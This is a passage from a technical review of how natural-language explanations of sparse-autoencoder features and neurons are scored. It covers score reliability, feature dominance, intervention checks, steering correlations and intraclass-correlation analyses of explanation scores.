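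The order of the passages may also have affected the scores. Zhang and Wang balanced the passages' positions in the test with 80 synthetic features, but they don't mention shuffling in their description of the main procedure, where they give the true ranking as A first, B second and C third. If the questions kept that order, a judge could score 100 percent by always answering alphabetically. The scores would then partly measure how often an explanation led the judge away from its default answer, although this alone would not create a difference between groups of features.

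### The features with the largest share of activation

Researchers usually weight every feature equally when they average explanation scores. Wang and colleagues, for example, reported a plain mean over 100 features for each dictionary. But some features are much more active than others. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang surveyed, which had thousands of features each, the ten that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8 percent of the activation on an input, and more than 30 percent in some SAEs. Anyone who breaks a model's activations down into features will see these few repeatedly, but a plain average would not show whether their explanations were worse than the rest.

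Zhang and Wang applied their method to more than 600 SAEs. The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8 percent, compared with 64.1 percent for the other three quarters, and scored lower in 65 percent of the SAEs.

A gap of 2.3 points is small, and the standardised difference of 0.28 is also small by convention. The calculated probability of such a result by chance is below one in ten million, but the calculation assumes that the SAEs are independent, and many of them come from the same layer of the same model. The plain average over all four quarters is about 63.5 percent. Counting only the top quarter would lower it by less than two points on average, but the difference can be larger in individual SAEs. The largest gap was 19.6 points, though with only 20 features in the top group, some large gaps will arise by luck.

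The gap also depends heavily on the type of SAE and the model:

| SAEs | Top quarter minus the rest |
|---|---|
| BatchTopK | −5.9 points |
| TopK | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | −4.0 |
| PAnneal | −3.2 |
| Standard ReLU | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Gated | +1.7 (not significant) |

Zhang and Wang suspect that their settings for JumpReLU and Gated left too many features active at once. The typical Gated SAE had 1,383, more than the number of activations it was meant to simplify. But the gap was also missing from the SAEs they trained on GPT-2 small, where the top quarter scored 2.7 points higher. Among larger models, the top quarter scored lower in 75 percent of the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, but in only 42, 50 and 42 percent of those for three sizes of Qwen3, no more than would be expected by chance.

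The gap, where it exists, has a fairly consistent direction. Zhang and Wang tested each of two explainers with each of two judges on six SAEs, and the top quarter averaged lower in all four combinations. The gap ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points, so its size depends a good deal on the models used. Allowing explanations of 30 or 60 words instead of 15 made almost no difference.

On two SAEs with ranking gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points, Zhang and Wang scored the same features with a yes-or-no task, which asked whether marked tokens fit the explanation. The gaps disappeared. They conclude that yes-or-no scoring fails to detect the problem. The explanations of dominant features may also be right about when the features fire and wrong only about how strongly.

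Checks without a judge suggest that dominant features mix concepts more than other features do. Zhang and Wang trained 105 SAEs on artificial activations made from 128 known concepts. For each feature, they measured the gap between its correlation with the best-matching concept and its correlation with the second best. In 71 of the SAEs, this gap was significantly smaller for the top quarter of features. Dominant features correlated more closely with their best concept than other features did (0.45 against 0.27), but they matched "either of two concepts" even better (0.62 against 0.36).

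Another check measured how reliably a concept is present when a feature fires. If the concept is present in a share $r$ of the firings and a share $p$ of all examples, the measure is

$$\frac{r-p}{1-p}$$

This measure is 1 if the feature never fires without the concept, and 0 if the two are unrelated. The top quarter averaged 0.08 to 0.09 and the rest 0.10 to 0.11, depending on the size of the dictionary. The difference is consistent over 210 SAEs, but all the values are close to zero. For example, if a concept is present in 20 percent of all examples, it might be present in 28 percent of the examples where a feature at 0.10 fires. Like the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on artificial data, these recovered the known concepts poorly, so they are a weak model of the features people find easy to explain.

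Dominance also does not necessarily mean importance, because it measures a share of activation, and a feature can be very active without having much effect on the model's output. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorts features that activate very often into types, one of which reads partly from directions with almost no direct influence on the next token.

### Firing rate and score

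Dominant features also tend to fire often, so frequency might explain their lower scores. To test this, Zhang and Wang paired each feature in the top quarter with a less dominant feature from the same SAE that fired about equally often, meaning that their firing rates ranked within ten percentile points of each other in that SAE. This kept 70 percent of the dominant features. The score gap was 1.6 points before matching and 2.1 points after it (95 percent interval 1.1 to 3.1), so frequency doesn't account for the gap. Stricter and looser matching gave gaps of 2.5 and 2.0 points.

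The type of feature might still affect the scores. Some of the very frequent features in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others fire on most words that carry meaning. Zhang and Wang told the explainer to describe what words, grammar or meaning the passages have in common, and showed it only 16 tokens at a time. A feature that tracks position in a paragraph would score badly under those conditions even if it had one clear function. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that matching features by frequency doesn't remove this problem.

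*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studied a model that predicts protein structures, found a more direct relation between firing rate and score. It used an intruder test with four genuine examples and one intruder, and called a feature interpretable if the average accuracy was at least 0.5. Guessing would give 0.2. Almost no feature in the high-frequency band was clearly interpretable. Matching features by frequency can therefore hide an effect. It had spoiled an earlier comparison of stable and unstable features by putting both groups in that band, where there was hardly any difference to find.

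None of this shows that frequency itself raises judges' scores. A judge sees an explanation and some passages but not the feature's firing rate, so frequency can affect the score only through the choice of passages, the scoring formula or the kind of feature. The formula can have this effect, as plain accuracy does on SAEBench's 14 windows. In the protein model, frequent features scored lower, and the intruder test involved no explanation for a judge to favour. Isolating an effect of frequency on the judge would require varying the firing rate while holding the accuracy of the explanation and the difficulty of the test passages constant, which none of these studies did.

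Zhang and Wang's survey provides little evidence about rare features. A feature had to fire in 80 sequences to qualify, which is 5 percent of the usual 1,600, so even the survey's "less dominant" features are fairly common. The rarest features in the dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues studied would almost never qualify.

### From known answers to ordinary features

Final-layer neurons are unusually convenient to test because people named their categories before training, and each name is short. A feature from the middle of a network may follow a pattern that no short phrase captures, so there may be no right explanation to rank first. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that final-layer units may differ systematically from hidden ones and advise against relying too strongly on this comparison.

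Even the concept a unit is meant to detect only approximates what the unit does. The bird probes agreed with the concept labels about 90 percent of the time. In that setting, ordinary correlation reached only 0.47 and recall 0.11. Some of those failures may be due to the probes, because an unreliable wing-colour probe may match another concept more closely than wing colour.

Oikarinen and colleagues also used the known answers to tune the formulas. Most yes-or-no formulas need a threshold above which a unit counts as firing, and they chose the one that worked best on a random 5 percent of the units. A researcher with ordinary features has no known answers to tune on, so the formulas that depend on a threshold may do worse in practice than in this experiment.

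Synthetic features have a different limitation. In the test with 80 features, the researchers started from rules they could put into words, so each feature had a correct explanation. The wrong explanation contained only one error, a kind that ranking is designed to detect. Real explanations go wrong in many other ways, and nobody has measured how often they confuse high and middle activations.

Larger synthetic benchmarks are closer in scale to a real dictionary but contain no text. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from known features, so researchers can check which ones an SAE has recovered. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with 16,384 known features, some far more common than others, to test whether other measures of SAE quality track the true quality. It names three measures that can be tested this way, none of which is an explanation score.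 The artificial activations are lists of numbers that don't come from passages, so an explainer and a judge would have no text to work from.

Failures on features with known explanations generalize better than successes. If recall doesn't distinguish "bird" from "flamingo" with perfect labels and a unit trained on flamingos, there is no reason to expect it to do better on an SAE feature with labels from a language model. Correlation's 0.88 generalizes less well because it depends on the units, the labels and, above all, the wrong explanations used in the test. For ordinary features, the relevant wrong explanations are the ones explainers actually write, such as "dates" for a feature that fires only on deadlines.

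## High-scoring explanations checked on new text and by intervention

Researchers don't know the right explanation for an ordinary feature, but they can test a proposed one. They can collect text that fits the explanation and check whether the feature fires on it. They can also change the feature's value while the model runs and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

### Three hundred explanations that scored at least 0.8

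In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues ran both checks on OpenAI's neuron explanations. They selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6 percent.

The researchers built two sets of sentences for each explanation. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence using each. If the neuron didn't fire on one of them, the explanation was too broad. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each word fit the explanation. If a word didn't fit, the explanation was too narrow. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 percent of them valid and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

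The explanations had a mean precision of 0.64, a mean recall of 0.50 and a mean F1-score of 0.56. Random pairings of explanations and neurons had an F1-score of zero, so the explanations carried information. But the neurons did not fire on more than a third of the words that their explanations covered, and the explanations missed about half of the firings in the test.

These figures don't estimate performance on ordinary text, because a rare word on GPT-3.5's list counts as much as a common one. The test was also stricter than OpenAI's claim, because it counted any activation above zero as firing. OpenAI said only that a score above 0.8 meant that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity.

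One of the 300 explanations was "days of the week". The neuron fired in the sentence "I have a music class every Wednesday evening", as expected. But the explanation was too broad, because the neuron did not fire on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, and also too narrow, because the neuron fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence that mentions no day.

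Huang and colleagues noticed that the neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and that the days it did not fire on had no "on" before them. "Things that follow 'on'" might be closer to the truth, though it doesn't cover "every Wednesday evening". If the neuron's strongest excerpts all contained phrases like "on Monday", an explainer would have had little reason to look beyond the days. The score would hardly have dropped either, since random excerpts seldom contain the cases an over-broad explanation gets wrong.

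Another explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers took sentences with words such as "negligible" and "minor" and replaced each with its opposite, such as "drastic" or "major". The neuron activated about as strongly as before. Of 100 explanations that were too narrow, the researchers found at least six that missed antonyms. Most of the others missed an unrelated but coherent concept that the neuron also fired on. SAEs are supposed to separate such concepts, so the recall of 0.50 may not apply to SAE features.

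### What the correlation of −0.1 shows

Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between simulation score and F1-score was −0.1. That sounds damning, but every score in the sample lay between 0.8 and 1. A correlation usually shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. If the correlation over all neurons is $r$, and the scores in the sample have only a fraction $u$ of their usual spread, the expected correlation in the sample is

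$$r_{\text{sample}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

This assumes that the relation is a straight line with the same amount of scatter everywhere. With $r = 0.5$ and $u = 0.2$, the result is 0.11. With 300 neurons, the 95 percent interval for the observed value is about −0.21 to 0.01, which excludes even that weak relation. From these data, we have no reason to trust an explanation that scored 0.95 more than one that scored 0.82. The sample contained no low-scoring explanations, so we can't tell from it whether an explanation that scored 0.9 is better than one that scored 0.2.

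### Explanations that change with the text

The explainer's wording also depends on the text the examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four text collections through BERT, an older Google language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers. They looked for the sentences with the highest activations in its last layer.

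For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date, such as the day of an air battle. In novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each collection alone would have supported a clear explanation, but the three explanations have nothing in common.

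To see how typical this was, the researchers labelled sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets held top sentences and which held random ones. Two people independently found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from neurons and 14 percent of the random sets. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Patterns were about as common for random directions in BERT's activations, appearing in 82 percent of sets.

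Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to how BERT arranges sentences geometrically. It places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region. Within a region, the sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a topic. New passages from the same collection would tend to repeat the pattern, so a judge could give the explanation a high score on them.

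Some patterns did hold in all four collections. The researchers sorted each collection by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common. This happened for 23 to 30 percent of word-neuron pairs in any single collection, and for 1.9 percent in all four.

This experiment used whole sentences and BERT's neurons, so its results are weak evidence about SAE features. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies may avoid the problem, because they predict a particular next token and the prompts came from a varied corpus. It concedes that the problem could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretations of SAE features are brittle in the same way and can change with the data.

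### Bad descriptions and bad features

When an explanation fails on new text, either someone described the feature badly or no short description would fit. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to tell these apart with four measures:

- Clarity tests whether text written from the description activates the feature. A language model writes the text, and random passages serve as the comparison.
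- Responsiveness tests whether real passages that contain the concept activate the feature more than passages that don't. A language model rates the passages for the concept.
- Purity uses the same rated passages to test whether the strongest activations are reserved for the concept.
- Faithfulness tests whether changing the feature's value makes the model write about the concept.

The first two measures use the same formula. If $A$ is the chance that a passage with the concept activates the feature more than one without it, the score is $|2A-1|$. Purity is an average precision, which falls when passages without the concept rank high. For faithfulness, the researchers multiply the activation by factors from −50 to 50 and let the model continue 50 passages. With $R_k$ for the share of continuations that contain the concept at factor $k$, the score is

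$$\frac{\max_k R_k - R_0}{1-R_0}$$

where $R_0$ is the share with the feature switched off.

One feature in the study fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Because the description was too broad, sentences about belts rarely activated the feature, and clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were high because the real passages that activated it contained the word. Another feature's description captured its main concept, but purity was low because the feature also fired strongly on other things. Puri and colleagues attribute the low purity to the feature rather than its description.

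The second diagnosis is less certain than the first. An overly narrow description, such as "closing dates for applications" for the deadline feature, also lowers purity, even if the feature has a single clear meaning. One would have to try broader descriptions before attributing low purity to the feature.

Puri and colleagues applied the measures to 1,000 features at a time. The table gives averages for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with descriptions from their own pipeline or from Neuronpedia.

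| What the descriptions are for | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, own pipeline | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 16,000-feature SAE, own pipeline | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 65,000-feature SAE, own pipeline | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 16,000-feature SAE, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 65,000-feature SAE, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

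Clarity falls most in the larger dictionary. Puri and colleagues suggest that its features are more specific and the explainer has trouble naming exactly what they respond to.

For neurons of a Llama model, they also compared the 10 percent of descriptions with the highest simulation scores to the whole sample. Clarity and responsiveness were only slightly higher in the top 10 percent, and purity was lower. The measures rely on GPT-4o-mini to write and rate passages. It agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93 percent of the passages that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79 percent of those GPT-4o rated as clearly containing it, so some of the low values may be due to rating errors.

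### Labels whose text leaves the feature silent

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example. Neuronpedia labels one feature of Gemma-2-9B as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". When a model wrote text from this label, it produced a sentence about an HTML template, and the feature's activation was zero. The new method's explanation names the programming language Dart and some of its libraries. Text written from that explanation gave an activation of 135.5, compared with a maximum of 80.6 in Neuronpedia's records.

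In the second example, a stronger explainer, GPT-5, labelled a Llama feature as responding to third-person singular verbs that end in "-s". The feature fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. The label covers "Hates", but it also covers thousands of other verbs that don't activate the feature. Text written from the label also gave an activation of zero.

These are two chosen examples, but the averages show the same pattern. In six layers of three models, text generated from Neuronpedia's default labels activated the feature 16 to 38 percent of the time. The rate was 19 to 54 percent for labels from GPT-5 and 27 to 58 percent for labels from the new method. The comparison doesn't include detection or simulation scores, so it can't show that a judge would have overrated the failed labels.

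The new method also had an advantage on this test. To train their explainer, He, Zhao and colleagues had it write several explanations of each feature, generated texts from each explanation, and rewarded the explanation whose best text activated the feature most. This favours explanations full of words that trigger the feature, such as the name of a Dart file.

### Swapping a neuron's value

Even if an explanation perfectly describes when a feature fires, the model may not use that feature. In their second check, Huang and colleagues tested for use with interchange interventions, in which they ran the model on one prompt with neuron values taken from another.

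Their illustration uses the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model should complete with 2024. The researcher first runs "The year after 2000 is" and records the value of a neuron explained as "years". Then the researcher runs the 2023 prompt with the recorded value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. In symbols, with $b$ for the prompt being run, $s$ for the source of the value $z$, $a$ for the neuron and $\tau$ for the part of the output that matters,

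$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

The accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which this holds. The experiment covered six concepts, including numbers, places and verbs, with two tasks per concept and 256 prompt pairs per task. Since a single neuron rarely represents a concept by itself, the researchers swapped groups of neurons. They ranked the neurons by GPT-4's explanation scores for the concept and swapped the top 1 percent, then larger shares up to the full set.

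Neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except that those chosen by explanations about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons that were highly active on the words for the concept and less active on the other words in the prompts did far better than either group. In the first layer, the top fifth of neurons by this measure accounted for 80 percent of the effect.

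The researchers picked the third group from activations alone, and it still contained influential neurons. So the difference between what activates a neuron and what the neuron does can't fully account for the explanations' poor result. The comparison was somewhat uneven, though, because the researchers picked the third group using activations on the test prompts themselves.

The poor result is also weak evidence about any single explanation. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. Even a true explanation would fail this test if the neuron had little influence, which may also be why neurons have a faithfulness of about 0.01 in the table above.

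### Describing what a feature does

If explanations based on inputs reveal little about a feature's effect, one alternative is to describe the effect directly. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model wrote about war. Together, the inputs and the output suggest a feature for trade wars and bidding wars, which neither conveys alone.

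They compared the usual descriptions, written from activating passages, with two kinds based on output. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction in the model's activations by the matrix that turns activations into token scores. The explainer then describes the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange runs the model on 32 random prompts with the feature held at a high value and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most. Neither method has to search a large corpus.

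Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, they generated one set of texts with the feature amplified and two sets with other random features amplified. GPT-4o-mini then picked the set that it judged to match the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

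The usual descriptions generally did better than VocabProj and TokenChange descriptions on the input test but worse on the output test. For one group of Gemma-2 SAE features, they passed the output test 49 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent for VocabProj and 55 percent for TokenChange. In most cases, descriptions that combined all three sources did better on both tests than descriptions from any single source.

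The most relevant comparison involves neurons of a Llama model. Another group had written several descriptions of each neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. This selection raised the pass rate on the input test from 86 to 90 percent, but the selected descriptions still did worse on the output test than descriptions based on output.

Both tests are lenient. One strongly activating sentence out of five can be enough to pass the input test, so the description "dates" might well pass when the feature fires only on deadlines. The output test requires only that the description fit the feature better than it fits two unrelated features.

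The SAEExplainer data include the same two tests and show a similar split. Averaged over the six layers, replacing Neuronpedia's default labels with GPT-5's raised the input pass rate by about 13 percentage points and the output pass rate by about 3. A better explainer that sees only activating passages apparently improves mostly at describing those passages.

A feature's input and output descriptions often agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the descriptions of 100 SAE features that had passed both tests. In 41 cases, the two descriptions were similar. In 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23 the output description was a more general version of the input description. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. Agreement is presumably rarer among features that fail one of the tests.

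Output descriptions also helped activate features that seemed never to fire. The researchers used tokens and descriptions from the two output methods to write prompts for features that Neuronpedia listed as dead. These prompts activated 62 percent of such features in the model's main stream of activations and 9 percent in its feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were only the start-of-text marker followed by a single token, so they don't show that the features matter in normal writing.

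Paulo and colleagues had proposed a score for such descriptions alongside detection and fuzzing. In intervention scoring, the judge reads text that the model wrote with and without a change to the feature, and the score is the increase in the probability it gives to the explanation $z$:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the change})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

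The size of the change has to stay fixed across features, because a strong enough change could make the model repeat a few words, which would be trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores. One of their features makes the model write words about reputation, but its explanation had a detection score of only 0.6. They suggest that a feature near the output can have a simple effect and a complicated trigger, since describing the trigger means summarising everything the model computed before it.

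### Interpretability scores and steering

Steering means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to push its writing towards a concept. If explanation scores predicted how well steering works, they would be useful even when steering wasn't measured directly. Wang and colleagues tested whether they do on 90 SAEs from three models, comparing each SAE's average SAEBench score with a steering score. A judge rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency, and the steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

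The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau_b$) between SAEs' interpretability scores and their steering performance was 0.298, with a 95 percent interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This coefficient is the share of pairs in which the two rankings agree minus the share in which they disagree. Ignoring ties, 0.298 means the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

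The correlation was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 features active at once and −0.22 for those with about 520, though each figure comes from only 15 SAEs. Part of the overall correlation may come from the descriptions. The steering judge checks for the concept named in the description, so a bad description can lower both scores.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33 out of 2. Across all 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and percentage improvement was −0.07 (interval −0.20 to 0.07). They conclude that the relation between interpretability and usefulness disappears for the features that steer best. This conclusion is too strong, because they correlated interpretability with the percentage improvement, not with the steering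 score after selection. An SAE that already steers well needs a larger absolute gain to reach the same percentage.

The study compared whole SAEs, so it also can't show whether the better-explained features within one SAE steer better. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) looked at individual features, using the tokens that each feature's direction promotes. Features steered well if amplifying them made the model produce those tokens, but were relatively ineffective if they only fired on those tokens, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that picking the features most correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to steer towards it.

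However, when *Steering LLMs?* (2026) removed the output-based measure from its method for selecting features, steering worked almost as well. It also reported much better steering results than earlier work had for SAE features. Whether researchers need to check a feature's effect before steering with it may therefore depend on how the rest of their method selects features.

### What input-based scores claim to measure

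Supporters of simulation, detection and fuzzing can reply that these scores were meant to measure only how well an explanation predicts when a feature fires, not the feature's causal role. OpenAI measured effects separately, with the ablation scoring that Atkinson and Feucht describe. But ablation scoring doesn't test whether an explanation describes a feature's effect either, because an explanation that predicts the activations perfectly gets a perfect score whatever the feature does to the output.

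This is a good answer to the results on interchange interventions, faithfulness and steering, but not to the precision of 0.64, the recall of 0.50, or the labels whose text did not make the feature fire. Those last three results concern when a feature fires, which is what the scores are supposed to measure.

The reply also doesn't help a researcher who uses the score for another purpose. Suppose the trade-war feature has the label "competition in business and finance" and a high detection score. A researcher who wants to detect business news can use the label if its precision is high enough, but one who amplifies the feature to get more business writing will get text about war, which they couldn't have predicted from the score. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that words such as "mechanism" blur this difference, because researchers use them without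 saying which intervention would support the claim. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that search for features, scores how selectively a feature activates separately from how well it steers.

Editing a model carries the same risk. Someone who wanted to change how GPT-2 XL handles places might alter the neurons with high-scoring explanations about places. Based on their interventions, Huang and colleagues expect this to work about as well as altering neurons picked at random.

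## Repeating the measurement with other texts, samples and models

A score can tell features apart only if it comes out much the same the next time someone measures it. Psychologists and medical researchers call this property test-retest reliability and usually measure it with the intraclass correlation (ICC). Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, report that official US guidance on patient questionnaires lists it among the key considerations. Applied to features, the formula in Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, is

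$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{features}}+\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The first variance comes from lasting differences between features. The second comes from shifts that raise or lower all the scores in a run together, and the third comes from changes that affect individual features. The ICC is the first variance divided by the sum of all three.

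The ICC can be low even when the error is small. If the features' lasting scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the error has one of 0.05, the ICC is 0.8. If the features' standard deviation is only 0.025 and the error stays the same, the ICC is 0.2. Hedge and colleagues point out that "reliable" therefore has two meanings that can conflict. It can mean that nearly every study finds an effect, or that a measure ranks individuals consistently. *Reliability and statistical power* gives the Stroop task as an example. People find it harder to name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour, and even small studies find this effect on average, but the task often ranks people differently when they repeat it.

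### Four changes to the pipeline

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), Sinie van der Ben and three colleagues measured the reliability of explanation scores. They used an SAE from one layer of Pythia-160M and one from Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. Gemini Flash, a Google model, judged every explanation and wrote most of them, each from up to ten passages of 32 tokens. The researchers then changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

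- The corpus was the Pile (the SAEs' training text), C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
- For each of five draws, they picked ten passages at random from a feature's 100 strongest and had a new explanation written.
- The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- For the paraphrase test, Gemini Flash reworded each explanation three times, and the judge scored all four versions on the same passages.

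They scored simulation, detection, fuzzing and the purity measure of Puri and colleagues. Their simulation prompt calls for one number per passage, not one per token, so the results may not apply to OpenAI's version. The table gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
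| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is good. Detection scores are reliable when the explainer or the wording changes, while simulation scores are reliable only when the wording changes. No score is reliable with a new corpus or a newly drawn sample, and fuzzing scores have poor reliability under every change.

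A test on Pythia used GPT-4o-mini as the paraphraser, because rewordings by the judge's own model might suit that judge unusually well. The ICC was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection, but it fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity.

A score can vary widely between draws even when the explanation barely changes, so comparing the explanations would not have revealed the problem. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The test passages must account for most of that range.

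### A shift that affects every feature

The draw results have an odd pattern. These are the average simulation scores over all features:

| | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

If each feature's passages were chosen independently at random, an average over 150 or more features would vary by only a few hundredths from draw to draw. The average here varies by more than half a point, and in the same way for two unrelated models. Purity shows a similar pattern. Something common to all the features must have changed between draws. Perhaps the program picked the same positions from every feature's list of 100 passages.

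This affects how to read the negative ICCs. The ICC estimates a share of variance, and the estimate can fall below zero, though a true share can't, if a feature's scores differ more between runs than the features differ from one another. For draws, van der Ben and colleagues used the one-way form of the ICC, which counts a shift of the whole run as inconsistency. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call this form misleading when such shifts are present. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that, without the shifts, the ICC for simulation would be about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. Both values are still very low, so the features' order did change a great deal.

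The draws may also have put rare features at an unusual disadvantage. On the Pile, 258 of the sampled Pythia features were active, but only 143 had ten activating passages. For the others, the list of 100 passages must have been shorter or have included passages that did not activate the feature.

### Stable averages and changing top tens

Detection had no such shift. Its average on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, yet the features at the top kept changing. An invented example shows how both can happen:

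| Feature | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| River names | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Film titles | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Web addresses | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Past-tense verbs | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Formal tone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *Average* | *0.70* | *0.70* |

The gains and losses cancel in the average. But someone choosing the two best features to study would pick deadlines and river names after the first draw, and web addresses and film titles after the second. The ICC is 0.22, close to the 0.18 for detection on Pythia.

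To measure this, van der Ben and colleagues compared the sets $A$ and $B$ of the $k$ highest-scoring features in two runs. They divided the overlap by what chance would give for $N$ features:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\Big/\frac{k}{2N-k}$$

A lift of 1 means that the two lists agree no more than random ones. The published lifts for Pythia correspond to approximately the following numbers of shared features in two top-ten lists, compared with about 0.4 or 0.5 by chance.

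| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.4 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Draw | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Explainer | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Paraphrase | 7 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

With a new explainer, detection had an ICC of 0.75, but the two top tens shared only one feature. The ICC describes the whole list, and the top can be much less stable. Detection scores are also coarse. With ten firing and ten silent passages, they move in steps of 0.05, so many features will be tied or nearly tied, and a single answer can move a feature into or out of the top ten.

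### Whether the judge is to blame

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude from the paraphrase result that fuzzing scores depend more on an explanation's wording than on its meaning. But their judge may have been close to guessing, since their average fuzzing scores all lie between 0.51 and 0.57, and guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues had a median of 0.76 with a different model and more passages per feature. If the judge was close to guessing, there were few lasting differences between features to detect, and the ICC would be low whether or not the wording mattered. The result is therefore good evidence against this version of fuzzing, but weaker evidence against fuzzing in general.

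In Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists and got 4.7 percent of its verdicts wrong. In simulations with that error rate, a related reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. On the real answers, the coefficient was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. Zhu concludes that evaluating the judge itself requires known correct verdicts or a deliberate change to the judge or its instructions.

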